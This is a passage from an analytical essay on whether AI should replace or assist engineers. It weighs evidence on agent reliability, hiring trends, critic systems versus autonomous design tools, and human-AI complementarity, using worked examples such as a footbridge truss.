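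Fifteen months later the comparison looks weaker. OpenAI's agents fail about half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, yet they are already useful because people take over the tasks they fail. Their odds of success nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 successes per failure in March 2026 to 0.85 in October. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the agents would reach 99% success around the middle of 2029 and 99.9% in the autumn of 2030. The forecast would be wrong if 99% were reliable enough, and roughly right if 99.9% were needed. This projection is weak because it rests on two data points, the mix of tasks changed between them, and none of the tasks involved a bridge. But the forecast no longer looks like a safe assumption for planning a product.

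Supporters of assistance can reply that AI's reliability lags behind its best performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants of a question. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably understates the models' reliability on everyday questions.

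A drop from 97% to 86% matters because engineering tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step design right 97% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, the whole design is right 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). To get the whole design right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests whenever a later step exposes an earlier mistake, as a failed simulation often does, but not when a mistake leaves every later result looking plausible.

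Many of those mistakes are likely to come from misreading images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 short questions ranging from reading text in a picture to tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Neither test is about engineering, but engineers work from drawings, photographs and scans of old plans.

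Suppose an agent reads the thickness of a steel plate on a scanned drawing as 8 millimetres when it is 6. Bending stress in a plate varies with the inverse square of its thickness, so the real stress is (8/6)² ≈ 1.8 times the stress the agent calculates. The equations still balance, the simulation runs without errors and the report looks finished. An engineer who checks the thickness against the drawing can catch the error in seconds and still leave the rest of the calculation to the agent.

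## The view that the choice is not either-or

When an agent calculates the stress and an engineer checks the plate thickness, the agent has automated one task and made the engineer better at another. Some researchers think such mixtures are normal, and that a firm whose policy is to replace engineers or to assist them will end up doing both.

### The automation-augmentation paradox

*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) responds to three business books that urged companies to prefer augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski accept that a firm has to choose for any one task at a given moment, because a person either stays involved or doesn't. But they argue that over several years, or across neighbouring tasks, automation and augmentation each lead to the other. They call this a paradox because the two also pull a firm in opposite directions. Their examples come from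 perfume and recruitment, not engineering.

At Symrise, a fragrance company, an AI system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between groups of customers and combinations of ingredients. The company's master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining those links, which improved the model enough that it could generate ideas for new fragrances without them. Similarly, experienced managers at JP Morgan Chase spent a year working with an AI system to remove biased or socially objectionable predictors of job performance, and then the bank automated the assessment of job candidates.

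Automation also created new work for the perfumers. They now had to enter each customer's objectives and constraints into the system, and change them when the results came out wrong. They then chose one of the proposed formulas by smell and refined it with the system's help, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

In engineering, the cycle might start with an AI system that drafts 200 brackets a year, 60 of which engineers have to correct. Suppose 45 of those corrections fix the same mistake, such as leaving no room for a mechanic to reach the bolts. The firm can write an automatic check for it, and the next year the engineers correct only 15 brackets. But the firm now needs people to maintain the check and to notice when a new pump has its bolts on the other side.

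The cycle can also run backwards. JP Morgan Chase's model learned from past employees, so if bankers start to need data-science skills that those employees lacked, recruiters have to work on the problem with the system again. A firm that switches from welded steel brackets to printed aluminium ones would be in a similar position.

Raisch and Krakowski warn against pursuing either aim alone. A firm that only automates cuts its costs, but so do its competitors, and its staff lose the skills they would need to change the process later. A firm that only augments pays for people's time at every step and keeps their biases, and its managers may spend more on a failing project to justify what they have already spent. They advise firms to move deliberately between the two while people keep overall responsibility. There is little evidence on how well this works. For the master's thesis *What Makes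 Human-AI Collaboration Work in Organisations*, Kohnen used Raisch and Krakowski's framework to analyse 28 interviews in about 22 firms, and had to add the supply of junior staff, which the framework had left out.

The paradox explains how work moves between people and machines better than it explains where the process ends. In the bracket example, AI cut the job from 100 hours to 70, even though checking took longer. If every later round also created some new human work but removed more, cutting the hours by the same 30%, the engineer would be left with 49 hours, then 34, and about 17 after five rounds in total.

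Raisch and Krakowski thought that technical and social limits would keep complex managerial work well short of full automation. One of their reasons was that a machine trained for one task could not take on others. That was reasonable in 2021, but general-purpose models now write code, analyse simulations and redesign stents.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

A more recent account, from two Princeton computer scientists, is about engineers and takes today's agents into consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into three layers:

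- **Deciding**: framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning.
- **Executing**: designing and writing the software.
- **Delivering**: testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining it.

Engineers move between these layers during a project. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the layers to a sandwich and argue that AI has shrunk the middle one while leaving the two outer ones largely unchanged. Engineers also have to understand the code, the business and the users to work in any of the three layers, and that takes time however quickly the code is written.

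They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. One can use these figures to estimate how much releases would rise if coding were instant. If writing code takes a share *s* of the work behind a release and agents make it eight times faster, releases rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/8). For that to equal 1.3, *s* must be about 26%, which is within the 9% to 61% that earlier studies found for the share of developers' time spent coding. Instant coding would then raise releases by only 36%, compared with the 30% already achieved.

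This estimate depends on how useful the extra lines are. Agents can write long-winded code, and some of it never gets used. If they only doubled the speed of useful coding, *s* would be about 46% and instant coding would raise releases by 86%, so better models could still speed up the middle layer a great deal. SWE-chat, a smaller dataset that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, suggests that waste is common, since only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the changes developers saved. Those developers volunteered to have their sessions logged, so they may not be typical.

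Narayanan and Kapoor think that better models won't remove the outer layers, for a different reason in each case. They think deciding will remain because firms compete. Once every bracket maker's AI can choose equally well between a casting and a welded plate, that choice no longer wins customers, so the firms compete on decisions that AI can't yet make, such as whether to offer a maintenance contract with the bracket. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

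Narayanan and Kapoor argue that delivering software still needs people because a team is accountable for what it ships. They think today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release critical software that nobody has fully tested and understood. Even if AI became reliable enough, people could choose to stay accountable through law, policy and professional norms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect software engineers to become something like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

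### Agents in the outer layers

The obvious objection is that agents have already started deciding and delivering. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) used a five-point scale to rate how much Claude decided for itself. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude decided more in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and office products. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of conversation elsewhere. Claude also decided more when making apps and websites than when translating, since a person who asks for a website in one sentence leaves most of the design choices to the machine.

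In delivery, agents now run tests and submit their own pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews a study of 456,535 pull requests by five leading agents. Maintainers accepted the agents' changes less often than human developers', and the agents tended to alter less of the code's structure. This is evidence for the sandwich, although agents have improved since the data was collected.

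The more telling evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where AI does an unusually large share of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half of the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that monitor the agents, so software now does part of the checking. Hiring managers have also put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise, as the sandwich account would predict.

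The outer layers are therefore shrinking too, though more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, agreeing that people will delegate more kinds of decisions as AI improves. Their reply holds only if people will always make some higher decision better than AI does. Growing complexity doesn't guarantee that, because a model that handles today's hardest decisions may handle tomorrow's as well. Their point that AI is too unreliable to ship unchecked code also depends on AI's capability, so better models could overturn it.

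Their argument about law and liability is stronger because it does not depend on what AI can do. It supports keeping engineers in charge, but it does not establish how many there will be. A crane, for example, needs an operator but does the work of many labourers.

### How people use AI now

Anthropic also publishes the best-known figures on whether people use AI to automate or augment their work. Its March 2026 report classifies conversations the same way as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Handing over a task, with or without later corrections, counts as automation, while refining work with the AI, checking work and learning count as augmentation.

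The June report gives no overall split. The newest figure is from February 2026, when 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, counted as augmentation, according to PPC Land. In November 2025, augmentation was 52% and automation 45%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic's September 2025 report found automation in 77% of use by businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. That share had fallen sharply by February, though this business use is still much more likely than chat to consist of direct instructions.

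None of these figures is a good guide to engineering. In February, 42% of the chat conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so fewer than half were about work. Coding has also been moving out of the chat product into more automated tools, so the 53% leaves out much of what software engineers do with Claude.

The split between automation and augmentation measures a style of use, which Anthropic describes as whether people prefer to collaborate with Claude or delegate to it. One engineer might hand every stress calculation to Claude, take on more projects as a result and persuade the firm to hire a colleague. An engineer at another firm might talk through each design with Claude and work twice as fast, and that firm might not replace a colleague who retires. The index would count the first engineer's conversations as automation and the second's as augmentation, although the first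 firm gained a job and the second lost one.

In the June report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Those who delegated more, measured by their share of automated sessions, were more optimistic about their pay and job security over the next year. This may be because people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more, and frequent Claude users are not typical workers. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs, but more than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs.

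### Few layoffs, fewer hires

So far there is little sign of firms dismissing engineers because AI has taken over their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, published in January 2026. In anticipation of what AI would do, 21% had made large staff cuts and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts after putting AI to use. The forecasts behind the early cuts may have been right, since agents have improved greatly since the survey.

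Some layoffs blamed on AI also turn out to have other causes. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division, across many roles. If AI had been replacing programmers, the cuts would have fallen on programmers across the company.

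Official filings show a similar pattern. Employers in New York State must file a notice before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off, or 0.2%.

Public announcements give a different count. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers had cited AI for 87,714 American job cuts in the first five months of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Live in the Future. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so an even spread would put roughly 5,000 of those cuts there. The two counts cover different periods and sizes of layoff, but those differences can't explain a gap between 5,000 and 46. Employers have reasons to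 misstate AI's role both in public and on legal forms. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than money trouble. On a legal form, a company may prefer to leave the box for AI empty. The true number probably lies between the two counts, but nobody knows where.

Layoffs may be a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite finds that AI affects employment through slower hiring, and they point out that dismissing people is expensive and that companies lose knowledge they need to use AI well. Federal Reserve economists estimated that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Their method doesn't count the self-employed,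 so some of the shortfall may be engineers who run their own companies.

A slowdown of that size matters much more to job seekers than to people who already have jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers and ten leave every year. It must hire 15 to grow by 5%, but only 12 to grow by 2%. Nobody loses a job, but a fifth of the vacancies disappear. If five of the 15 used to go to new graduates and all three cuts come from those posts, graduates find two openings instead of five.

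The data on young workers fit this pattern. A Stanford study found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, according to TechInformed.

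Anthropic's own hiring has changed in the same direction. The Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from 华尔街见闻, says that junior staff fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The company tripled in size over the past year, so the fall in the junior share overstates the fall in the number of juniors hired. If it now hires three times as many technical people, 9% is as many people as 27% was. Researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing ahead of an expected stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

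For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff. Neely notes that a vendor's interviews with its own customers can suggest a pattern but don't measure it across all businesses. The companies also weren't chosen for employing engineers.

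Slower hiring today need not mean fewer engineers in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software engineers to hold up or even rise, because people have bought much more software as it has become cheaper since the 1950s. That argument may not apply to structural engineering. If design makes up a tenth of the cost of a bridge and AI cuts the cost of design by 30%, the bridge becomes only 3% cheaper, and few towns will build another bridge because of that saving.

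## Whether the aim changes what gets built

Software that makes bridge design cheaper could design the bridge and leave an engineer to approve it, or it could help the engineer design it. In the past, the aims of replacing and assisting engineers led to very different programs. They still lead to different products, although companies can now build both kinds around the same general AI model.

### Two tools for one truss bridge

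Suppose a town needs a 24-metre footbridge that rests on two steel trusses, which are frames of straight members joined in triangles. Sizing a truss means choosing a cross-section for each member that is strong enough without wasting steel. One company builds a program called the "sizer" to do this in the engineer's place. Another builds a program called the "critic" to help an engineer do it. Because their aims differ, the two companies make seven design decisions differently.

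| Decision | Sizer, built to replace | Critic, built to assist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of success | Share of bridges it sizes correctly alone | How much better engineers' bridges are with it than without it |
| Information it needs | Everything that affects the sizes | Enough to find some common faults |
| Output | A finished list of sizes | Comments on the engineer's list |
| Who goes first | The sizer | The engineer |
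| Uncertainty | Pass or fail for each member | The assumption behind each comment |
| Work left to the engineer | Approving the list | Choosing sizes and judging the comments |
| Handoff | Returns the whole job when it finds no solution | None, because the engineer has the job throughout |

The top edge of the truss, called the top chord, shows why the information matters. If each truss carries 10 kilonewtons per metre, the bending moment in the middle is 10 × 24²/8 = 720 kilonewton-metres. In a truss 2 metres deep, this squeezes the top chord with 720/2 = 360 kilonewtons. A squeezed member can buckle, meaning it bows sideways and gives way. The load at which it buckles is proportional to 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the distance between the points that hold it in place.

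Suppose a chord section buckles at 900 kilonewtons when braced every 4 metres, which leaves plenty of margin. But this footbridge has no overhead bracing, and its uprights are so flexible that they effectively brace the chord only every 8 metres. The same section now buckles at 900/4 = 225 kilonewtons, so the bridge would collapse under its design load.

If the sizer's input form has no box for bracing, the sizer will choose the weak section every time. Its builders have to foresee every fact that could matter, because nobody will add the missing ones later. The critic needs only a rule that compares the bracing in the engineer's calculation with the bracing on the drawing. Without that rule, it would miss the mistake too, and the engineer might take the lack of a warning for approval.

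The order of work involves a similar trade-off. An engineer who starts from the sizer's list may look for reasons to accept it, while one who uses the critic has already chosen sizes to compare with its comments. But on an easy bridge, the second engineer spends hours on sizing that software could finish in seconds.

The sizer's builders could also list its assumptions, but they have less reason to, because their measure of success does not depend on whether an engineer understands the list.

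### From expert systems to critics

Builders of design software faced the same choice in the 1980s. An expert system makes all the important decisions itself, so it needs a knowledge base that covers the whole task before it starts. Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues, in *Embedding Critics in Design Environments*, explained why this rarely worked for design. Knowledge of the field keeps changing, clients' requirements become clear only during the work, and the knowledge a design needs is spread across several people. Expert systems were also brittle, so a small change in the problem could make their rules useless.

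The group at the University of Colorado built critic systems for kitchen design instead. Like a bridge engineer, a kitchen designer has to fit standard parts together under safety rules for a client who has not fully decided what to ask for. An early system called CRACK led to JANUS and then to HYDRA. *JANUS* (Fischer, McCall and Morch, 1990), a report for the US Army, describes the second of these.

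In HYDRA, the designer places appliances on a floor plan, and the program checks each change against the rules attached to the appliances involved. One rule requires a stove that gives off heat to be more than 12 inches from any window with flammable curtains. When a kitchen breaks this rule, the designer sees the message "Stove-1 is not away from Window-1".

That message does not explain the danger, so the designer can click on it to read arguments for and against the rule. The designer can then ask for an example from a catalogue of earlier kitchens, either one that follows the rule or one that breaks it. The designer decides whether to move the stove.

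JANUS could judge a kitchen only by general standards, so it often gave irrelevant advice. HYDRA also used information about the client. In an example by Fischer and colleagues, a designer called Bob puts the dishwasher too far from the sink, and one of the system's critics points out that plumbing guidelines require it to be within a metre. He moves it to the right of the sink. Another critic recommends the left side, because Bob has entered that the main cook is left-handed. Then he remembers that the family wants to sell the house in two years and switches to a resale perspective, in which the advice is to put it on the right because most buyers are right-handed. HYDRA let Bob choose between the cook and the buyers, whereas an expert system would have had to make that choice itself.

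Critics, programs that comment on a person's design, are the clearest case in which the aim changed what was worth building. One study found that general critics with only 24 rules helped both amateur and expert designers, though those rules were not enough to design a kitchen. A program that has to do the whole job fails if its knowledge is incomplete, but one that only comments can use whatever knowledge it has.

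The critics had problems too, and current AI assistants share several of them. CRACK's users were free to ignore its criticism but found it hard to judge when they should. Some users of Framer, a critic for designing windows on a computer screen, did not understand the reasons for its advice and tended to follow it blindly. This over-reliance appeared more than thirty years ago, long before assistants could write fluent explanations.

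Timing the criticism was also difficult. When critics ran only on request, designers often waited until they thought they had finished, and by then mistakes were hard to fix. Critics that ran all the time caught problems earlier but broke professional designers' concentration. For example, a comment about double-bowl sinks could distract a designer who was deciding where to put the refrigerator.

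Updating the rules was even harder. In one set of user studies, no participant managed to change the system without help from the person running the study.

There is little evidence that critics lead to better designs. In tests of JANUS with people ranging from beginners to expert designers, everyone finished the task, and computer science students learned enough from the critics to design reasonable kitchens. But Fischer and colleagues were evaluating their own system, and their report does not compare these kitchens with ones designed without critics.

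Today's general models avoid many of the problems that made expert systems fail. A model can work from a vague brief, ask whether the cook is left-handed and draw on far more than 24 rules. The old argument that software cannot hold enough knowledge to replace designers is therefore much weaker. But it still matters as much as it did in kitchen design when the software interrupts and how it keeps people from following advice they don't understand.

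### Radiologists and pilots

In medicine, a tool built to work alone can fail to help as an assistant. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists, using an AI tool that did better than two thirds of them. On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but seeing background information that the AI lacked did.

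The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated those predictions as independent of their own information. For example, suppose a disease starts at even odds and a shadow on the scan raises the odds to 3 to 1. If the AI also arrives at 3 to 1 because of the same shadow, the odds are still 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A radiologist who counts the two readings as separate evidence multiplies them and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. Likewise, if the engineer and the sizer both work from a drawing that omits a water pipe under the footbridge, their agreement is no evidence that the load is right.

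Autor and Manyika write that doctors' diagnoses became less accurate with an AI tool for reading scans, and they blame the aim behind the tool. Its makers designed it to read scans as a radiologist would, but without the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use. It gave doctors little idea of when to trust it, so they often overrode its confident predictions and accepted its uncertain ones. The study of the tool reports no average improvement, which is a weaker result than a decline.

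The experiment also cannot show that a tool built for discussion would have done better, because it did not include one. Agarwal and colleagues come closer to the case for replacement. They argue that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, not to a radiologist with AI help.

In aviation, the trouble came when the autopilot handed control to the pilots. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed sensors iced over. The fault was fairly routine and temporary, but the autopilot needed airspeed data, so it disconnected as designed and left the pilots to fly. They had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they faced inconsistent information and at least 19 warning and caution messages. They put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift,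 and it crashed into the Atlantic. David Mindell, an MIT historian whom Autor and Manyika quote, writes that the aircraft was "perfectly good". The crew could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level.

With the autopilot on, the pilots did not need their expertise for most of the flight, but they needed it at the hardest moment. This is one of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation".

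Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. The display combines the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol that shows where the aircraft is going. The pilot keeps flying, so if the screen fails during a landing, there is no sudden handoff of control. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with the display than when the aircraft lands itself.

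That comparison may be unfair, because crews may choose automatic landing in worse conditions. The display would not have replaced the autopilot on Flight 447, since pilots use the display mainly for take-off and landing, and it also depends on airspeed data. The display shows that builders can help an expert without taking over, but not that they should have done so for a ten-hour flight.

Engineers usually have days to respond, while the pilots had minutes. But if the sizer fails the day before a deadline, the engineer receives a half-finished bridge design with about 50 members and has to work out why each one is the size it is, which an engineer working with the critic would already know.

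### What builders get rewarded for

Most inventors seem to aim at automation. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, drew on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents from the previous decade. Patents that build on existing technology mostly matched predictable tasks, while more disruptive patents matched mental and unpredictable tasks. Both kinds mainly matched tasks that people do alone, and few matched tasks that people do together.

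This is only indirect evidence about aims, because a person who works alone can still need help rather than replacement. A patent on the truss critic would match the task of sizing members just as well as a patent on the sizer. It is also hard to tell from a patent how companies will eventually sell or use the invention.

Constantinides and Quercia suggest several reasons for the pattern. Tools that work well with people are harder to design, and cutting labour costs pays off sooner. They also think that the people who file and fund patents tend to value efficiency and control, and that research on how people use computers seldom reaches industry. AI patents have cited 13.4% of the publications from the main conferences in that field, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision. The other explanations are plausible, but Constantinides and Quercia offer less evidence for them.

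Benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete, may also push builders towards replacement. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Turing Trap*, and Haupt argued for evaluating people and AI together. Their proposals include paying crowdworkers to take part, running randomised trials to find which changes to a human-AI team improve its results, and holding ongoing competitions. Benchmarks such as CentaurEval now test people and AI together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe their goal as an economy in which human labour stays relevant.

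Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument and add that tests of human-AI teams would reward abilities that most benchmarks ignore, such as asking good questions, expressing uncertainty and helping people learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the team less effective, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

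The choice of test can decide which version of a tool a company releases. In an invented example, one version of the sizer gets 90% of bridges right but returns only a list of sizes, so engineers catch 30% of its errors. Another version gets 85% right but shows its assumptions, so engineers catch 70% of its errors.

| Version | Right on its own | Errors engineers catch | Right after an engineer's check |
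| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sizes only | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| Sizes and assumptions | 85% | 70% | 95.5% |

A company that tests the software alone will release the version that gives only sizes, while a company that tests it with engineers will release the version that also gives its assumptions. Neither company needs a view on whether AI should replace engineers. The calculation assumes that engineers never change a right answer to a wrong one, as the radiologists sometimes did.

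Tests with people take much more of engineers' time. A company can run a new version on 200 past bridges overnight, but if 40 engineers each spend an eight-hour day on it, testing one version takes 320 hours of work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose testing AI alone for basic screening, using simulated people for quick trials of collaboration, and saving real people for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and too few biases. This is a serious weakness because tired and biased people are the most likely to accept a wrong answer.

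### What developers want to keep for themselves

Many software developers want AI to be something close to a critic. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, analysed a July 2025 survey that asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI. The developers wanted AI to take over the work around their craft but not the craft itself, a pattern the researchers call "bounded delegation".

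Of the 353 developers who gave substantial answers about writing and maintaining code, half wanted help cleaning up old code. They wanted the AI to make small changes that a person could review, and to stop at the agreed boundary even if it found more to clean up. Another 28% wanted checks that find bugs and missing tests while they write, similar to the checks JANUS made on kitchen designs. Like JANUS's users, they complained that existing tools gave generic advice with little connection to the change they were making.

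The 223 who wrote about design and planning had similar wishes. About 28% wanted a partner that proposes several architectures and explains the trade-offs, and 21% wanted software that looks for gaps in their own design. They wanted the AI to show its sources, flag uncertainty and ask about missing requirements instead of inventing them. They also wanted to make the final decision themselves.

Choudhuri and colleagues report that developers drew this boundary even around tasks they thought AI could plausibly do. They conclude that the boundary reflects professional identity, accountability and ownership, and is unlikely to move just because models improve.

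But an earlier paper from the same survey, *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), gives reasons for doubt. It found that developers kept AI away from system design partly because it lacked context and made things up. Better models could remove that objection. It also found that the more a task was part of a developer's professional identity, the less open they were to AI support for it, but the more they used AI for it. Both effects were modest. When identity was one standard deviation higher, openness was 0.09 standard deviations lower and use was 0.15 higher. So what developers say they want to keep may not reliably predict what they will hand over to AI.

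Other reasons will outlast better models. One developer would not delegate the final code review because "my approval puts my name on it".

The survey covered one company, had a response rate of about 15%, and predates today's much stronger agents. Developers' preferences also do not show which tools produce better software, and they do not determine what gets built, because employers usually choose the tools.

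### How staff respond to the threat of replacement

Staff may also respond to what they think their employer is trying to do. For *The automation trap* (2026), De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer surveyed 1,294 workers in January 2026. Half of those in retail and professional services believed that their company was using AI to eliminate their jobs rather than to empower them. De Neve and colleagues argue that such beliefs affect how people adopt AI, how hard they work and whether they stay, and predict that companies that automate will make early gains and then decline.

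A survey like this can show at most that distrust and half-hearted use of AI go together. It cannot show that one causes the other, because workers at a struggling company may both expect layoffs and have little time to learn new tools. A survey from a single month also cannot show a decline over several years, so that prediction rests on other studies and on argument. Niederhoffer works for BetterUp, a coaching company that benefits if employers invest in their staff.

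An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. One presented neutral facts about AI companies, one described productivity gains from AI and one described job losses.

Managers who saw the video on job losses scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on their intention to adopt or advocate AI than managers who saw the neutral video. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average. Their staffing intentions were also 0.2 standard deviations lower, so they did not plan to hire people in place of AI. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers already had a favorable view of AI.

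The experiment's video script cited forecasts of job losses and warned managers that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team". It did not mention their employer's plans or describe any tool as a replacement or an assistant. The experiment therefore shows how managers react when they expect AI to eliminate jobs, which is only part of how they might react to a replacement framing. Merritt and colleagues also measured managers' intentions just after the video, not what they did at work.

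If managers react to real products in the same way, vendors have a reason to call their software an assistant whatever they designed it to do, which would make the label a less reliable guide to the product.

### When one model serves both aims

Expert systems and critics used to need separate programs. Today a company can use one general model for both jobs by changing its instructions from "size this truss" to "comment on these sizes". GPT-6 Astra redesigned a stent, but an engineer could also ask it to review one. On this view, the model's abilities and cost determine how engineers work, and the builder's aim makes little difference.

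Price is a strong reason to think so. Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Designing the footbridge with the critic takes 20 hours of the engineer's time and $50 of model use. With the sizer, the engineer spends two hours checking its list, and model use costs $200. The design costs $2,050 with the critic and $400 with the sizer. If the bridges are equally safe, few towns will pay another $1,650 so that an engineer can choose the sizes.

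Better models also reduce the advantage of designing for people. In the invented test of two sizers, the version that showed its assumptions did better because engineers caught more of its errors. If the accuracy of the version that showed only sizes rose from 90% to about 94% before engineers' corrections, it would do equally well, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

The objection is weaker where a model still makes errors that matter, because how people work with it can then change the result. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan that compared two ways of using language models in creative work. Using the model as a sounding board, which comments on a person's own draft, brought non-experts' work closer to the quality of experts' work. Using it as a ghostwriter, which produces the main draft, made experts' work worse because they stuck too closely to its draft.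 Creative writing differs from engineering, but the ghostwriter resembles the sizer and the sounding board resembles the critic.

The product around a model matters too. Claude usually decides more for itself in Anthropic's coding agent than in the company's chat and office products. Part of the difference is probably that people who want to delegate choose the coding agent. But the company that builds a coding agent also decides which files it can read, which tools it can use and when it has to ask permission.

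An AI developer's aim can also affect the model before anyone builds a product with it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks steer progress and mostly reward confident, definitive answers. A laboratory that trains its model to do well on benchmarks has little reason to teach it to stop and ask whether the top chord of a truss is braced.

Defaults influence even engineers who never think about the vendor's aim. If the truss software opens with a finished list of sizes, an engineer in a hurry will probably start from it. If it opens with an empty table and comments as the engineer fills it in, the same engineer will start by thinking about the loads. Both screens could use the same model, and the engineer could switch between them in the settings, but someone has to choose the default.

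Employers make the remaining choices through what they measure and how many people they employ. Engineers have more reason to check the software's sizes, rather than just accept them, if their firm counts the errors they find as well as the bridges they finish. Staffing can have an even larger effect. An engineer who reviews four footbridges in a 40-hour week, each with 50 members, has 12 minutes per member. If layoffs raise the load to 20 bridges a week, that falls to less than two and a half minutes, and the engineer will have to accept most of the sizes without checking them, even if the vendor built the software to assist.

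## Whether engineers working with AI outperform either alone

An engineer and an AI achieve complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, only if together they outperform both the engineer alone and the AI alone. For example, an engineer who checks a bridge truss sized by software improves the design only if they fix more members than they make worse. If the team outperforms the engineer but not the AI, the firm could get better designs by leaving the engineer out, though it may have other reasons to keep one.

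### When review helps

Suppose an AI sizes 1,000 truss members and gets 900 right. An engineer reviews the list, fixes 40 of the 100 wrong sizes and makes some of the correct ones wrong. The review improves the list only if the engineer spoils fewer than 40 (4.4%) of the 900 correct sizes.

Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *o* the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong, and *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer fixes. After the review, the share of right answers is *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This is more than *p* only if *o* is below *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The table gives that limit for a reviewer who fixes 40% of the wrong answers.

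| AI answers that are right | Right answers the reviewer may spoil |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | under 40% |
| 75% | under 13.3% |
| 90% | under 4.4% |
| 99% | under 0.4% |

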